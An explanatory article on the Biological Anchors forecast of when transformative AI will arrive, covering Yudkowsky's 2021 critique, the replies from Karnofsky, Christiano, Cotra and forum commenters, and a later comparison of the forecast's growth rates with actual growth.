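# Replies to Yudkowsky's critique of the biological anchors forecast by Christiano, Cotra and Karnofsky

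## The forecast, Yudkowsky's critique and who replied

Bio Anchors ("biological anchors") is a method for forecasting when someone will build transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution's. Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, worked on it from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). ("Timelines" is the field's word for a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive.) In the report, Cotra asked readers not to share its key graphics widely because its conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's view. People still read it closely, because Open Philanthropy was probably the largest funder of AI safety work and its beliefs about when transformative AI would arrive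 affected where the money went.

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the whole approach. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered him at length. Cotra and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered in comments.

### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra compared the computation a developer would need to train a transformative model with the computation the best-funded project could afford. Both change every year, and her forecast depends on when the second catches up with the first. She measured both in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training is the long trial-and-error process that sets a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, and it takes far more computation than running the finished network.

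Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra guessed from biology. Scott Alexander (2022) goes through the arithmetic in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*. Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that the human brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. The middle figure of 10^15 comes from counting about 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second, at one FLOP per firing. Cotra multiplied this by ten, guessing that human designs would be less efficient than evolved ones, which gave 10^16.

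A network of that size would have around 10^15 parameters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had about 10^11. Cotra estimated from how training compute had grown with model size that training the larger network would take 10^30 FLOP, multiplied by a factor for the "horizon", which is how long the system must act before it can learn how well it did. That takes a second with a slot machine but might take ten years with a new company. She was unsure what the horizon would be for transformative AI and ran the estimate with short, medium and long horizons, three orders of magnitude apart.

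Three more anchors come from elsewhere in biology. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the roughly 10^9 seconds it takes a person to grow up. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the time since neurons appeared (10^16 seconds) by the number of animals alive at any moment (10^20) and by the computation an average animal does (10^5 FLOP per second, treating the average animal as a nematode worm). The genome anchor treats the amount of information in human DNA as the parameter count of a model with a long horizon.

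| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement of how plausible each anchor is, and they add up to 90%. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains in its guide to the report that she kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The lifetime anchor gets little weight, presumably because it is close to the compute already used for GPT-3. If 10^24 FLOP were enough, someone should have stumbled on transformative AI while building GPT-3's successor. Most of the later argument uses 10^43 for the evolution anchor, where Cotra has 10^41. The larger figure comes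 from Yudkowsky's essay, in which an unnamed person on the internet comes up with it in 2006.

The forecasting step needs three trends. Write C for the computation an anchor demands with 2020 methods, A for the factor by which better algorithms have since cut that demand, S for the dollars someone will spend on one training run, and F for the FLOP a dollar buys. Training becomes affordable in the first year when

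C ÷ A ≤ S × F

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed every two to three years (a rate that later proved much too slow), and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of about 1% of national GDP.

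In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so the medium-horizon anchor of 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars. If both halving times are two and a half years, there are eight halvings of each kind by 2040, which together cut the cost by a factor of about 65,000, to some $150 billion. Spending by then is also somewhere above $100 billion, so the anchor becomes affordable around that date. The long-horizon anchor costs a thousand times more and becomes affordable much later. In the full model each anchor is a wide range of values instead of a single number, and the probability for any year is the weighted share of that range that has become affordable.

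The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled having summarized it as about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Participants in the debate therefore often call it "the 2050 forecast".

Alexander stress-tested the forecast by changing several inputs at once. He shifted weight onto the lifetime anchor, dropped the long-horizon one, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, slowed economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but some of his changes had opposite effects on the date, so this is a weak test of what happens if one important input is badly wrong.

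The model estimates the probability that some project could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI system with methods like those of 2020, if trends continue as usual. This is different from the probability of transformative AI itself. Cotra discussed the difference in the report, and much of the later argument is about how to get from the first probability to the second.

### What Yudkowsky argued

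Yudkowsky published his critique, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, on 1 December 2021. It is a fictional dialogue of about 20,000 words in which Yudkowsky appears as himself and argues with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, the futurist Ray Kurzweil in the early 2000s, the person with the 10^43 figure in 2006, and a character called "OpenPhil" in 2020. He uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) where Cotra uses transformative AI, and both sides mostly treat the two as the same event.

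Yudkowsky invented that last character, and nobody at Open Philanthropy wrote its lines. At one point he leaves its answer blank and notes that he cannot predict it. Karnofsky's main complaint in his reply is that "OpenPhil" defends assumptions Cotra never made.

Yudkowsky's most basic argument is that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that you can learn nothing about one from a figure for the other. He compares computation to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would conclude that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone can see that chips and neurons use energy in unrelated ways. He thinks the same holds for computation, and that we fail to notice only because we know so little about how either a brain or a future AGI would use it. One known difference is that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second,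 so the brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things in parallel, while a chip can perform a billion steps one after another. The same total number of operations can therefore produce very different amounts of thinking.

In Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on when the computation available, which is rising, reaches the amount required, which falls as people learn more about building minds. The computation available is easy to graph. To graph the amount required, you would need to know how fast knowledge grows and how much computation each level of knowledge saves, and Yudkowsky held that nobody knows either.

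From this he concluded that AGI would come by a route nobody yet knows, at least if it took until 2040. Cotra's model accounts for better algorithms by steadily halving the computation needed. Yudkowsky objected that this describes people doing the same thing with less computation, whereas AI researchers have repeatedly replaced one kind of method with another. His example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. A winning entry of 2007 averaged the outputs of 107 separate models, because there was then no standard way to get better answers by using more computation in one model. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, changed that within a few years.

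He also proposed testing Cotra's rate of progress against the past. Her rate implies that methods became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should therefore match anything deep learning could do in 2021 if given fifty times the computation, and Yudkowsky thought this plainly false. Outsiders could check this argument more easily than anything else in the essay, and it drew some of the most technical replies.

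Yudkowsky also drew on the history of such forecasts. Moravec used calculations based on the brain to predict strong AI around 2010, and others followed with new biological quantities and new dates. Yudkowsky saw Cotra's forecast as the latest of these. He also mocked forecasts for always putting strong AI thirty years away, a pattern known as Platt's Law.

Finally, Yudkowsky claimed that Cotra's forecast was probably too late. He argued that knowledge of how to build AI accumulates and is rarely lost, so the computation needed by the most efficient known method should fall, perhaps abruptly. He pictured a scale with the evolution anchor at one end and the computation of a single brain at the other. Someone in 1960 with an unlimited computer might have had to re-run evolution to produce a mind. Gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that trains today's networks, had already moved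 the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards the single brain, and he expected it to move further.

This argument fits awkwardly with the rest of Yudkowsky's critique. If biology is uninformative about the date, it cannot show that the forecast is too late, and if the method whose compute Cotra estimated might never work, the true date could just as well be after 2050. Yudkowsky has his "OpenPhil" character raise this objection and admits there is "some justice to that". He then separates his claim that the biological estimate is uninformative from his own view of AI, on which Cotra's dates are too late. He calls the two-ended scale a clever argument for people who insist on anchoring to biology, and does not rely on it. A reader could therefore accept his case against the method and still have no particular reason to expect AGI early. He declines to name a median year, saying only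 that his behaviour implies one well before 2050.

Another character in the dialogue, Humbali, insists that Yudkowsky should shift his forecast towards Open Philanthropy's dates simply because he might be wrong. Yudkowsky based Humbali on someone he had met, and stated that Open Philanthropy does not argue this way.

### Who replied, and where

Karnofsky wrote about the forecast before Yudkowsky published his critique. In August 2021 he summarised the method for general readers on his blog, Cold Takes. Later that year he wrote a post for sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021). In it, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard and explained why he still found the report useful, mainly as a soft upper bound on how long transformative AI might take.

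Karnofsky (2021) replied directly in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, posted on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, on 23 December 2021. He argued that most of the critique was aimed at claims the report does not make, and that the report's resemblance to earlier forecasts does little to discredit it. About half of the post is quotation, because he thought critics too often misdescribe what they attack. He called Bio Anchors the biggest influence on his timelines apart from trust in other people's judgement.

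Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and then ran an alignment research nonprofit, left several comments under the essay, which he said he had only skimmed. He asked which forecasting method Yudkowsky thought had done better, objected to Yudkowsky's portrayal of Moravec, and used computer chess data to compare the gains from hardware and software. In the same thread, Cotra replied to a reader who had brought up testing the method against the past. Her one short, technical comment was about what it means to say that a task "requires" a certain amount of computation in a given year.

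All three had a stake in the report. Cotra wrote it, Karnofsky ran the foundation that had asked for it, and Christiano had helped Cotra with it and was engaged to her. Others also criticized Yudkowsky's essay. Alexander described the comments on it as "pretty negative", although Yudkowsky had founded the site where they appeared. The top-voted comment came from Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, who argued that forecasters should give most of their attention to computing power.

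Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky had already been arguing about some of this for months. In September 2021 they debated whether AI advances smoothly or in jumps in a long online chat, later published, with chess and Go as their main examples. The chat was separate from the replies to the essay, but Christiano continued its argument with his chess data.

Alexander's review appeared on his blog Astral Codex Ten on 23 February 2022 and became the usual introduction to the dispute for people who had read neither document. He explained Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's essay, then went through the comments and Karnofsky's reply. He thought the report deserved some weight, but its dates were so close to what he already believed that it hardly changed his mind. In February 2026, he compared the forecast with five years of data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). A rebuttal, *Contra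 Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), appeared on LessWrong within days.

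## The report as a soft upper bound

Karnofsky's main defence of Bio Anchors begins with a brute-force way to build transformative AI. A developer trains a neural network about as large as a brain by giving it an enormous number of tries at the hardest tasks people do, and pays whatever the computation costs. If this would work, someone will probably have built transformative AI by about the year it becomes affordable, either by brute force or by a cheaper method found in the meantime. The argument doesn't require guessing what that method is, because developers can ignore any method that needs more computation than brute force, and one that needs less would make transformative AI come sooner.

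Write T₁, T₂ and so on for the years in which other routes open up, and B for the year in which brute force becomes affordable. Transformative AI then arrives in the year

min(T₁, T₂, …, B) ≤ B

however many of the other routes turn out to be dead ends. The bound is soft because B is itself a guess, and because something other than computation could hold up the brute-force route even after developers can pay for it.

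Cotra made this argument in the report, in a section on what happens if transformative AI comes by a different path. As quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she wrote that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route". Many separate technologies could transform the economy together, with no single giant training run, or someone could build a transformative system with a kind of AI that does not descend from modern machine learning. Yudkowsky's "OpenPhil" character talks as if Cotra had never thought of the second case, so Karnofsky's complaint on this point is fair.

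Other forecasters have since used the same reasoning without the biological anchors. Epoch AI built a model that starts from the compute needed to train a large network to imitate human reasoning. It describes the result as a soft upper bound because someone may find a way to automate the same work with less compute.

### A bound or a best guess?

If brute force is only one route among many, the chance that it is affordable by a given year should be lower than the chance of transformative AI (TAI) by that year. Cotra therefore wrote that her probabilities "should be underestimates", and some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that they were. But she added that other distortions push the estimates up, so it was unclear whether they were too low overall. She chose to read them "as a rough central estimate for when TAI will be developed".

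Cotra's remarks about particular years help explain how one number can be both an upper bound and a best guess. She expected the model's probability for 2025 to be too high, because a developer who could pay for the computation would still have only a few years to assemble data, test for robustness and satisfy regulators. She expected its probability for 2075 to be too low, because by then someone would probably have found an entirely different path. So the true curve of probability against time should be steeper than the model's, starting below it and ending above it. If the two curves cross near 2050, the model's median is about right, even though its probabilities are too high before then and too low afterward.

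Nothing in the model puts the crossing there, though. Cotra admitted that she was weighing "a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" in her head, and that a properly transparent analysis would handle each one separately. Anyone who cites 2050 as an upper bound is using her argument about cheaper routes and leaving out her reasons for moving the date back again. (2025 has passed without transformative AI, but the model gave that date less than a 10% chance anyway, so this hardly tests her.)

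Karnofsky put more weight on the bounding reading than Cotra did, taking the report as a set of limits on what a reasonable person could believe. He contrasted Bio Anchors with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature and add up the best estimates. Bio Anchors leaves out influences that are sure to matter, so in his view it cannot pinpoint a year. He also did not expect the brute-force run to happen. He thought it more likely that narrow AI products would earn money, attract investment and collect data on how people use them, until some combination of systems could automate enough of science to be transformative.

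| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

On Cotra's projections, developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing by 2060, and they would have had forty years to work on everything else. By 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation that animals have ever done. Karnofsky would therefore be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He would normally translate that into a 60% or 65% chance that it arrives by then, but he lowered the figure to 50% because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof.

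These numbers are a much weaker bound than the phrase suggests. Karnofsky left a one-in-three chance that transformative AI comes after 2100 or never. The brute-force argument supports only the lower end of each range. It is a reason not to go below 25% for 2060, but it doesn't justify staying under 50% for 2036, since someone could find a method that needs less compute at any time. Karnofsky set that upper limit because every case he had heard for 2036 needed several uncertain things to go right, and he saw no particular reason to expect a wholly new method within fifteen years. Yudkowsky disagreed with him mostly about the upper limit.

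### Whether the brute-force route works at all

If brute force never works, B is infinite and the inequality above is true but useless. Yudkowsky makes this objection in the only passage of his essay that, as far as Karnofsky could tell, deals with the bounding argument. His "OpenPhil" character asks whether the calculation is at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the architecture can produce human-level intelligence, an assumption he calls "not only tentative but probably false".

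He guessed what would happen if someone scaled the exact GPT architecture up to what Cotra calculates as human size and trained it with the techniques of 2021. He mostly expected its performance to level off not far beyond GPT-3, so that "it behaves like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 did not exist yet, so he meant whatever model came next.

Yudkowsky added that Cotra's inputs, such as the number of parameters and of training examples, might not describe the first successful AGI, which could contain a large component that isn't a neural network. This point matters for a forecast that tries to pinpoint the date, but it does little to weaken an upper bound, because a different design getting there first is just one of the routes that take less compute. The objection to the bound depends instead on the guess about GPT.

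Karnofsky agreed that the exact GPT architecture would probably not be enough. But he thought something "not too far off" was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve the methods and the training environments. He slightly changed the claim Yudkowsky had judged and called the new version "tentative and probably true". Neither he nor Yudkowsky argued the point at length, though much depends on it.

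The models built since then bear on the question, although nobody has run the experiment Yudkowsky described. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Thomas Kwa worked on a study that measures progress by the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, defined as the time they take a person. He stands by its main finding that this length doubles every six or seven months, a rate that implies roughly hundredfold growth between GPT-4's release and the end of 2026. He also says the benchmark is close to saturation, meaning it is running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart.

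Developers did more than scale up GPT-3 to build these models. They still train a large network by gradient descent to predict the next word, but they then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, and let it write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Yudkowsky's literal guess could still be right, because progress might have levelled off without these additions. But Karnofsky's argument required only that something close to the GPT approach keep improving, with new techniques allowed, and so far it has. We don't yet know whether it will lead to transformative AI, so the evidence makes the bound more believable but doesn't prove it.

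### The 20-watt analogy

Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky's comparison with the brain's 20 watts by describing a world in which he would take a forecast based on power seriously. In that world, people would have a reasonable measure of the power that does useful work, and AI systems would improve fairly reliably as they used more of it. The systems would have shown insect-like abilities at about the point when they used as much power as an insect. They would have come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption only recently, and would just be starting to succeed at things like vision and speech, which presumably took a lot of evolutionary optimization. No better measure would be available. He thought computation met these conditions about as well as anything could, and that the main reason to want more power is to do more computation. He also expected human engineers to come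 closer to the brain's efficiency in using computation than in using energy.

Alexander gives a sillier version of the analogy in *Biological Anchors*. A Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space, estimates its diameter, and predicts that people will have spaceships once they can build ships as big as the moon. He can extrapolate from centuries of growth in ship size. His forecast doesn't meet Karnofsky's conditions, because larger ships were not getting any closer to space. Neural networks trained with more computation, however, were getting better at the tasks people cared about.

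Karnofsky's insect condition is the weakest. Cotra's evidence for it includes a comparison between DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system and a honeybee, which use about the same amount of computation and seemed to her about equally impressive. Alexander reasonably asked, "Impressive at what?" Without this condition, Karnofsky can still point out that more computation reliably gives better AI. That is a good reason to measure computation, but it does not show that anything special happens at the brain's total.

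### What a distant bound says about the near future

Yudkowsky was even harsher about the evolution anchor, calling the 10^43 figure "just not a relevant fact". Karnofsky found this hard to understand. He argued that people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did, so if evolution needed 10^43 operations to produce human minds, human researchers should need no more. He accepted that 10^43 might be a bad median.

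In the comments under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, the user Veedrac asked what anyone could do with such a number. Commenters worked out that 10^43 operations would take a hypothetical computer using the sun's entire output about a year. Veedrac asked why it would matter what that computer could do if AGI comes long before anyone builds it.

One commenter answered with a thought experiment in which every government bans AI experiments that use more than ten times the computation of today's largest system, and then someone proves that a hundred times would be enough for human-level AI. Nobody will ever reach a hundred, but you should still expect AI sooner, because ten may well be enough after some more research. Veedrac replied that the example depends on the gap being only tenfold. Programmers often make an existing algorithm ten times more efficient, but they almost never make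 one 10^10 times more efficient without moving to a different class of algorithm, and at that point the computation the old one needed is not much of a guide to what the new one needs.

Veedrac then asked what would change if the evolution estimate had been 10^60 instead of 10^43. A commenter answered with arithmetic. Suppose you believe that 10^23 FLOP, roughly what GPT-3 took, is too little for transformative AI and that 10^43 is enough, and you know nothing else. There are twenty orders of magnitude in between. With no reason to favour any of them, you spread your probability evenly, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution:

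probability per order of magnitude = 1 ÷ (43 − 23) = 5%

If developers can use four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 did, you should give them a 20% chance of success. With an upper bound of 10^63, there are forty orders of magnitude to cover and each gets 2.5%, so the same four give only a 10% chance. The upper bound therefore affects near-term expectations even if nobody ever comes close to using that much compute.

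The lower end of the range matters in the same way. When Epoch AI built its own model, the largest training run had used around 10^25 FLOP without producing transformative AI, and Epoch adjusted its distribution for that. In the simple version above, ruling out everything up to 10^25 FLOP leaves eighteen orders of magnitude and raises the probability of each to about 5.6%.

Veedrac was surprised that anyone would defend this as a general rule. Showing that interstellar travel is possible with fuel N times better than ours doesn't imply an even chance of managing it with fuel √N times better. And if neural networks level off before reaching AGI, they will do so regardless of where the evolutionary bound lies, because brute-force evolution is a different algorithm.

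The commenter defended the rule as a first guess, to be revised as soon as you know anything more. They added that a very slow algorithm is often an important sign that a problem is solvable, and that reductions from 10^40 to 10^30 steps seem routine in traditional computer science, for example in graph problems.

Both have a point, but about different situations. For someone who has no idea whether AI is one year away or a thousand, 10^43 is useful information. But Cotra had her neural-network estimates to go on, and she gave the evolution anchor little weight. So Veedrac is right that moving that anchor would change her forecast much less than the arithmetic suggests.

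### Missing data

Another commenter, greghb, challenged the bound for a different reason. He had worked on benchmarks for language processing and thought the report treated data as an afterthought. He argued that GPT-3's developers were lucky because people had already written an enormous amount of text, and a model can learn from it by predicting the next word. If that text contains too little of what a transformative system has to learn, more computation won't help. Developers would need other data or simulated environments to train the system in, and nobody knew what those should look like.

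The reply was that money can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion on 2,000 professionals, paid $100,000 a year for five years, to collect data and build environments. Humans become intelligent without reading the whole internet, so the necessary data can't be very exotic. Cotra had also held back 10% in case every anchor was too low, which already allowed for this problem. The replier attributed about half of that 10% to data and environments, and told greghb to raise the figure to 25% in Cotra's spreadsheet if he thought it too low.

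greghb was not persuaded. He suspected that buying data looks easy because we mostly know about the cases in which someone managed it. An infant's brain comes out of a long evolutionary process that has already prepared it to learn from ordinary life, and a newly initialized network does not. He wanted an analysis of what the right data would be and how to make it, on the same level as the analysis of computation. The other commenter agreed that this would improve the model, while still doubting that the problem was so hard.

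Developers have since done much of what the reply described. They pay specialists to write difficult problems, and they build environments in which models practise programming and other work. greghb doubted that language models were learning any physics from the textbooks they trained on, which now looks too pessimistic. But he was right that text prediction would not be enough, and that someone would have to build whatever else was needed. The year when the computation becomes affordable is an upper bound only if this other work is finished by then.

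### The cost of simulating a world

For the evolution anchor, Cotra counted the computation done by animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment, which a developer would also need to re-run evolution. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, raised this objection and thought the omission could amount to many orders of magnitude. A world as simple as the video game Minecraft takes very little computation, but one with a realistic atmosphere could overwhelm any supercomputer.

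Cotra had considered the problem in the report. For a model that works only with text, code, images or video, running the environment takes almost no computation. In video games, running the game takes about as much computation as running the AI that plays it. She thought the model would probably account for most of the computation in richer environments as well, though she was not confident.

Someone who answered Sempere tried to estimate how much computation simulating the environment would take. Cotra's estimate implies about 10^25 FLOP for each second of evolutionary time, so another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would make no real difference. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 10^12 FLOP per second for every 10-metre square, roughly what a good graphics card provides and probably enough to simulate the landscape in detail. But if every nematode worm needs its own graphics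 card, the total rises by about seven orders of magnitude, from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP. Under the log-uniform rule, each order of magnitude above GPT-3 would then get a 4% probability instead of 5.6%.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt set out to extend Sempere's criticism but found it hard to make progress. They instead estimated how much computation all the solar energy Earth received over evolutionary history could have powered at the efficiency of living things. They got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the human brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body's. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, so she had probably not undercounted the computation that animals did. But a digital computer may need far more operations to simulate a storm or a forest than any animal performs by living in one, and the limit based on sunlight doesn't include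 those operations. Sempere himself thought his objection should change people's timelines by only 0.1% to 10%, depending on how much they had relied on the evolution anchor.

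## Computing power, new ideas and the use of the model's structure

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky gave two cases to show that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, which halves compute requirements every two to three years, does not fit the past.

Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. At Cotra's rate, someone restricted to methods from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the computation. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The same rate implies that the computation needed had halved three or four times since 2006, so the methods of 2006 should have produced professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. But in 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were only starting to publish a technique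 for training networks of several layers, and it did not work for as many as a dozen. It is hard to believe that 16 times the computation would have been enough to match AlphaGo with those methods.

Yudkowsky expected Open Philanthropy to reply that its model fits the past very well. He said this wouldn't persuade him, because someone who knows how AI turned out can look through a thousand trends for one that fits. He was around at the time and did not recall anyone using such a trend to predict the AI of 2020.

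### Cotra's definition of a compute requirement

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, wanted to see an answer to this backtest. He guessed that Cotra would call her halving time an average over many tasks, some of which had improved much faster. In her reply, Cotra mostly discussed what it means for a task to "require" some amount of computation in a given year.

Cotra imagines a team of good researchers, about as many as worked on AlphaGo, who work only on one task for two to five years, starting in year Y. Their budget can be more money than exists (she suggests ten quadrillion dollars), and they can spend it on unlimited supplies of computation, data and low-skilled labour at year Y's prices. The task's technical difficulty is the cost of the best plan they can come up with. The "year Y compute requirement" is the amount of computation they would buy under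 that plan.

Cotra called this definition convoluted, but said it was the best she had managed in about ten hours of thinking. She wanted it to reflect that nobody can turn computation into a solution overnight, and that the computation a task needs falls over time. By this definition, she thought a good team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with "somewhat more compute", and AlphaGo several years earlier with "significantly more", though she wasn't sure of the ratios.

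This partly answers the backtest, because Yudkowsky holds the methods fixed and Cotra doesn't. A team that started in 2006 with an unlimited budget would have had until 2011 to invent new methods, and could have tried many ideas that real researchers couldn't afford to test. But nobody knows what such a team would have invented, so her claim is very hard to check. "Somewhat" and "significantly" are also much vaguer than the factors of 2 and of 8 to 16 that her halving time implies.

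Cotra's definition doesn't match her data very well, either. According to the passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she took the rate mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained leading image-recognition networks until each performed as well as AlexNet had in 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Like Yudkowsky, Hernandez and Brown compared finished methods and made no allowance for what a well-funded team in 2012 might have discovered.

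Cotra lengthened the 16 months to two or three years for other reasons. Researchers cannot yet aim directly at a transformative task, as they can at a narrow benchmark, and such a task might need progress on vision, language and motor control together. She added that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

### Chess, and what a new algorithm does

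Shulman argued for concentrating on computing power because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. Much software progress also depends on hardware, since researchers with more computation can run more experiments. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy challenged this argument. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the standard way for older game programs to search through moves, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computation, and whether a 1960s-style chatbot could compete with GPT-3, however far someone scaled it up.

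Mark Xu, another researcher in the thread, suggested that each algorithm has a range within which more computation helps, and beyond which it helps very little. An old and a new algorithm may perform about equally well on a small computer, but the new one performs better on a large computer because it can use the extra computation. Old methods would then fail Kosoy's tests badly, even though most of the improvement came from the growth in computation, which the new algorithm made usable.

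Christiano compared how much hardware and software had contributed to progress in computer chess, and by his measure hardware contributed more. He compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a program about twenty years newer. He avoided later versions of Stockfish because they contain neural networks, and he wanted to leave out computation used during development. An entrant in 1995 with modern software could have won while spending about 50 times less on computation than the winner did, while one with modern hardware could have spent far more than 1,000 times less.

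But Christiano pointed out that software looks far more important than hardware if you ask instead how to reach the standard of 2015, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". In a part of the comment quoted in *Biological Anchors*, he also addressed sudden leads in AI, concluding that a chess project that travelled back in time with twenty years of software progress could have spent at most 50 times less than the leader.

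A fiftyfold saving in twenty years is a halving every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra assumed. But no realistic amount of extra hardware would let the old software reach the 2015 standard, so there is no useful halving time for that standard. Yudkowsky's backtest uses targets like this, which is why the ratios of 2 and 8 to 16 look so silly.

A halving time makes sense for transformative AI, and the model can use it, if the methods of 2020 would get there with enough computation, but not if they level off first, as Yudkowsky predicted for GPT. Kosoy pointed out that Xu's picture makes this problem worse for the anchors that assume a brain-sized network. If every algorithm eventually stops scaling, today's may do so before it reaches brain size, and the next one may need a completely different amount of computation. Xu replied that the change from one algorithm to the next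 should bring a fairly predictable gain in efficiency. Kosoy asked why it would, and nobody in the thread gave a good answer beyond pointing to the past trend.

### A new paradigm by 2040?

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky agreed with Yudkowsky that dramatically new approaches to AI were a distinct possibility, but he objected to confidently expecting one to dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been among the main contenders for as long as the field had existed. Researchers may have changed paradigms more often before 2012, but he thought this was probably because they were making less progress.

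He also complained that Yudkowsky mostly accused Bio Anchors of ignoring the possibility of an early paradigm change, without arguing that one would happen. That is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky did argue that three decades is a long time in a heavily researched field, and that developers look for the cheapest route instead of following the one a forecaster has picked. But these are reasons to expect cheaper methods, and they don't show that those methods will be anything other than deep learning.

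As an example of what might come next, Yudkowsky picked "mixture of experts", which splits a network into parts and uses only some of them at a time, though he said he didn't expect it to go anywhere. It has since become common in large language models, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Developers still train these models by gradient descent, and Cotra's forecast can easily include the technique as a reduction in the computation needed.

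### Using the model without the anchors

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that transformative AI would probably come earlier than Cotra's dates, and that her halving time was too long. He thought ordinary progress was slower than a halving every two and a half years, but that occasional breakthroughs made the average faster. He still used the model. Its test for when training becomes affordable, C ÷ A ≤ S × F, works for any requirement C, so he replaced the six anchors with his own distribution over orders of magnitude.

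He thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods, and reported that Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. In *AI Timelines*, a later discussion with her, he said their main disagreement was that he put the training requirement a few orders of magnitude lower. Epoch AI made the same kind of substitution in its own model, estimating the requirement from how language models improve with scale.

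A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky, adamShimi, replied that you still have to know how much computation AGI needs, and in Yudkowsky's view you can't know that until you are close to building it. Kokotajlo had no direct evidence for his number. But people have to decide whether to start a PhD or a ten-year research project, and they will have some belief about that amount whether or not they write it down. Writing it down at least lets two people find out whether they disagree about the amount or about how fast developers are approaching it.

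### The growth rates after 2020

In his February 2026 retrospective, Alexander compares the growth rates in Cotra's model with the actual rates. He uses John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. Crox took his figures for actual growth from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
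| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is the forecast total divided by 1.3.) Cotra forecast spending and the price of computation well, even though she was writing before the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that error makes up about three quarters of the gap.

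Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet was an easy target. Later research found that the apparent rate of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task, and that progress at the frontier is much faster. Christiano had found something similar in chess. Alexander had written in 2022 that the model wasn't very sensitive to this input, but in his stress test he only shortened the halving time to 18 months, and the actual figure is under eight months.

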